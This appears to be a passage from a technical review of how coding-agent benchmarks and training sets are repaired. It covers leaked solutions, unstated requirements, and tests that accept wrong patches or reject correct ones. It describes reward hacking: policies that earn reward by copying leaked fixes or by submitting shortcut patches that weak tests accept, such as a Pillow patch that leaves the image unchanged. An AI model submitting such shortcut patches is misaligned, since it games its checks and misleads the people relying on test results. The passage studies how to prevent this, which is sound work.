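The leak check may have rejected some good repairs, because leaks are hard to judge. Dan and colleagues report that engineers who reviewed the automated audit of SWE-bench Pro rejected its claims about 45 tasks. Of the rejected claims, 26 were that an instruction gave away the solution. A strict check still makes sense for training, since a leaked solution would let the agent earn the reward by copying.

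### Rewritten issues and requirement lists

Liu and colleagues rewrote far more issues with far fewer failures. Their judge attempted 1,235 rewrites, and they rejected two for leaving out part of the original text. The remaining 1,233 make up 16% of their 7,500 curated tasks.

This success rate is not comparable with the 31% in SWE-Gym, because the judge had already discarded tasks whose tests require details of the reference fix, and the remaining tasks were easier to repair. Also, no second model checked the rewrites for leaks. The judge was told to describe what must happen but not how, and to keep the original wording and examples. In the Cookiecutter task, it extended the requirement from failed hooks to any failure after the program has started creating the project.

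SWE-bench Pro takes a third approach, in which people write lists of requirements in advance. These lists can omit some requirements, and they can also reveal too much of the solution. Dan and colleagues found that long requirement sections often transcribed the reference fix. One instruction for the email program Tutanota named the error-handling block to change. The repaired version states only which error the application should report when decryption fails.

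In their revision of the benchmark, the team repaired 119 tasks that had an unstated requirement. Most of these repairs are short additions that give an exact value, string, order or function signature. The team discarded another 22, including those whose tests check how the developers happened to write the fix.

The SWE-Gym repair checks a list against the tests one assertion at a time. This should catch more omissions than writing a general specification, and it keeps the additions short, so they are less likely to contain hints.

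### Does a complete statement make the task too easy?

Spelling out requirements could make tasks easier and less like real work, where users leave much unsaid. In dvc-4005, for example, the issue is about metrics and plots, but the test calls a function named `DvcTree.open` directly. The repaired task text has to name this function, which also tells the agent where the fix belongs. The base model solved seven of eight attempts after the repair, up from zero, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from fairer grading and how much from the hint.

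To separate the two effects, a developer could take patches written before the repair and grade them without the disputed assertion. If they pass about as often as patches written after the repair, the new text probably contained no useful hint. In moto-4846, the exact message gives little information about where the bug is, so most of the gain probably came from fairer grading.

Some repaired tasks become too easy for training. Zhang and colleagues left 11 of their original training tasks out of the audited set because the base model solved the repaired versions in all eight attempts. Such tasks provide no gradient for that model at the start of training, although they could still suit a weaker model.

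Complete task instructions can still leave plenty of difficulty for weaker models. After the revision of SWE-bench Pro, scores on a set of 51 hard tasks ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, even though the team had edited the instructions for 39 of them. The best system solved 99.4% of the tasks in the revised benchmark, which seems to support the objection, but the clearer instructions account for only part of that score because the team also repaired the grading program and removed 89 tasks.

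The loss of realism is also limited, because a good repair adds only requirements that the agent could not have inferred and leaves it to work out the rest from the repository. Developers who want agents to handle vague requests could instead build tasks in which the agent can ask questions.

### Loosening a test can admit wrong patches

Aggarwal and Hu tried repairing the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They took 108 tasks whose tests both of their judges had flagged as too strict, and 2,186 patches from leading agents that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests to accept other reasonable fixes, without seeing any of the agents' patches.

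An edit was valid only if at least one fail-to-pass test still failed on the original code, the reference fix passed, and patches that had passed the old tests also passed the new ones. The model produced a valid edit for 93 tasks and declined to change the other 15. With the edited tests, 61% of the 2,186 rejected patches passed.

Some of those patches may still be wrong, because any weaker test lets more patches through. To measure this, the researchers took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged and had the model loosen one requirement in each. This let 29% of the previously rejected patches pass. Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 newly accepted patches. In four of these five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

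One edited pylint test accepts any absolute path that contains the program's name, so it would accept the wrong path /tmp/pylint. None of the three checks would catch this problem, because they never run a wrong patch that attempts the fix.

Youden's index, $J$, is the acceptance rate of correct patches minus that of wrong patches, and it shows when loosening the tests is worthwhile. The figures in this table are invented.

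| Tests | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 40% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Too strict, then loosened | 95% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Sound | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Sound, then loosened | 100% | 20% | 0.80 |

Loosening the tests improves those that are too strict but damages those that were already sound. The index also understates the damage if the wrong patches share a shortcut, because the policy can learn to use that shortcut more often. A developer could guard against this damage by writing plausible wrong patches for each task and rejecting any test edit that lets one pass.

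Dan and colleagues never edited a test to match an instruction, because weaker tests would change what the benchmark measures. This matters less for a training set, which has no published scores to keep comparable. Repairing the task statement is still safer where it works, because it leaves the tests as strict as they were.

### How often tests accept wrong patches

Many tests accept wrong patches even without being loosened. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct patches from the base model that passed the tests on their 512 audited tasks. They counted a patch as a false positive only if both model families judged it incorrect and a script confirmed that it broke existing behaviour. By this standard, 26.1% were false positives. Both families judged 36.6% correct, and the other 37.3% were undetermined.

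The 26.1% rate could be too high or too low. Two people checked 15 of the false positives. One judged 10 of the patches incorrect and the other judged 12 incorrect, which would lower the rate to roughly 17–21%. But the count leaves out patches that only partly fix the issue and wrong patches for which neither family produced a working script.

A task's difficulty is a poor predictor of false positives, which are incorrect patches that pass the tests. They made up between 19% and 36% of the passing patches at every solve rate, whereas tests that reject correct work were concentrated in tasks that were never solved. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 had at least one false positive.

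Liu and colleagues counted tasks instead of patches and found that a wrong patch earned the full reward on 5,351 of 17,861 tasks (30%). The true number could be higher, because the judge may have missed successful shortcuts on other tasks.

In one of these tasks, from the image library Pillow, inverting a black-and-white image causes an error. The test that determines the reward calls the inversion function but doesn't check the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes.

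The problem was most common in Scale-SWE, affecting 35.5% of tasks, compared with 21.8% in SWE-rebench V2. Scale-SWE writes its task statements from the tests, but this doesn't help the tests catch patches that ignore the issue.

### Turning counterexamples into tests

Zhang and colleagues built new tests from the scripts that had exposed false positives. Each script gives the same output before and after the reference fix, but a different output with the wrong patch, so it can serve as an extra pass-to-pass test.

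They kept a test only if it accepted the original code and the reference fix, rejected the wrong patch, and accepted every other passing patch not classed as a false positive, of which there had to be at least one. They then ran the tests on half of the passing patches from earlier training runs and deleted any test that rejected a patch, unless both families judged that patch incorrect. This left 493 tests for 143 tasks.

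These rules protect correct patches but discard many useful tests. In a task from pydantic, a library for checking data, five of seven distinct passing patches were false positives. The researchers built five tests and discarded four, because those four each rejected a patch on which the two families disagreed. The remaining test caught one of the five wrong patches. Another 81 tasks with false positives got no new tests, most often because no other acceptable patch was available for comparison.

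Liu and colleagues strengthened tests on a much larger scale. For each of the 5,351 tasks, an agent received the issue, the reference fix and editable copies of the tests. It could tighten existing checks or add new ones, but each change had to follow from the issue or the project's established public behaviour.

One of these tasks is to extend doccmd, a program that runs commands on code examples in documentation, so that it can process whole directories. A patch could pass the original tests even if it looked only for files ending in .md or .rst and ignored any other endings the user had configured. The agent added a test with a custom ending, which such a patch fails.

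The procedure produced stronger tests for 4,909 tasks (91.7%). The only required check was that the reference fix passed the new tests and the original code failed them, which is the same check that had admitted the weak tests. The team later added a requirement that the new tests reject a specific shortcut, but applied it to only 20 tasks.

### Two training results that seem to disagree

Both teams trained models with and without the stronger tests while keeping the tasks the same.

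| | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Training tasks | 512 | 4,889 |
| Tasks with strengthened tests | 143 (28%) | Nearly all |
| Runs per version | 3 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, original tests | 62.6% | At most 55.5% up to step 350 |
| SWE-bench Verified, stronger tests | 62.6% | 59.1% at step 200 |

Zhang and colleagues found no detectable change from the added tests. On SWE-bench Pro, the average score was 1.1 points higher with them, but only because one run scored 61.6%. The other two runs scored 55.6% and 54.9%, both below the 56.2% average without the added tests.

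The policy also barely adapted to the new tests. Its training reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower with them, but the researchers found nearly the same drop when they applied the new tests to patches from runs trained without them. In the two runs that allowed a comparison, training with the new tests raised the share of patches that passed them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points.

In the other study, the model trained with stronger tests scored higher at every step where the researchers compared the two. Its score at step 200 was at least 3.6 points above the other model's best score, which is more than the roughly two points the researchers treat as noise. However, this comparison rests on a single pair of runs, and a repeat could give a smaller gap.

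Coverage is the most obvious explanation for the difference. In a random sample of passing patches from training, 29% were false positives, and the added SWE-Gym tests caught 25% of those. The new tests therefore corrected the reward for only about 7% of the sampled patches. Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks where their judge had found a wrong patch that passed. This makes any benefit easier to detect, but the benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection, where most tasks have no such finding.

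Training length may also matter, because a policy needs time to discover shortcuts and to learn that they no longer work. The SWE-Gym runs ended after 80 updates, while the other comparison continued for at least 350.

The benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, which could hide some of the benefit. A policy that broke existing behaviour less often might not score higher. The SWE-Gym tests target this kind of breakage. Most of the tests added by Liu and colleagues instead fail on the original code, so they check whether the patch fixes the problem. Benchmark tests are more likely to detect an improvement in fixing the problem, which could explain why only one study found a gain.

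Grading the finished models with stronger benchmark tests would help settle this. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose added tests reject about 20% of leading agents' patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. If the SWE-Gym models trained with the extra tests did better under the SWE-ABS tests, the original benchmark would have hidden a real improvement.

### New tests can be unfair too

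A test written to catch a wrong patch can also reject a correct one. Liu and colleagues used an agent to strengthen the tests. The agent could see the reference fix, so it could unintentionally write tests that required a choice specific to that fix. Its instructions prohibited this, but the required check did not run other correct patches, which could have exposed such tests.

The SWE-Gym tests went through a stricter screen but may still reject some correct patches. The researchers held back some passing patches while building the tests. Of the held-back patches that the tests rejected, both model families judged 96.1% incorrect, and the other 3.9% may include correct ones. Even a low rate of such errors can matter if the wrongly rejected patches share a reasonable design, because training would then discourage that design every time the task came up.

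Developers should check any change to a test against correct patches that differ from the reference fix and against plausible wrong ones. Earlier rollouts can supply many of both, but someone still has to judge which patches are correct.
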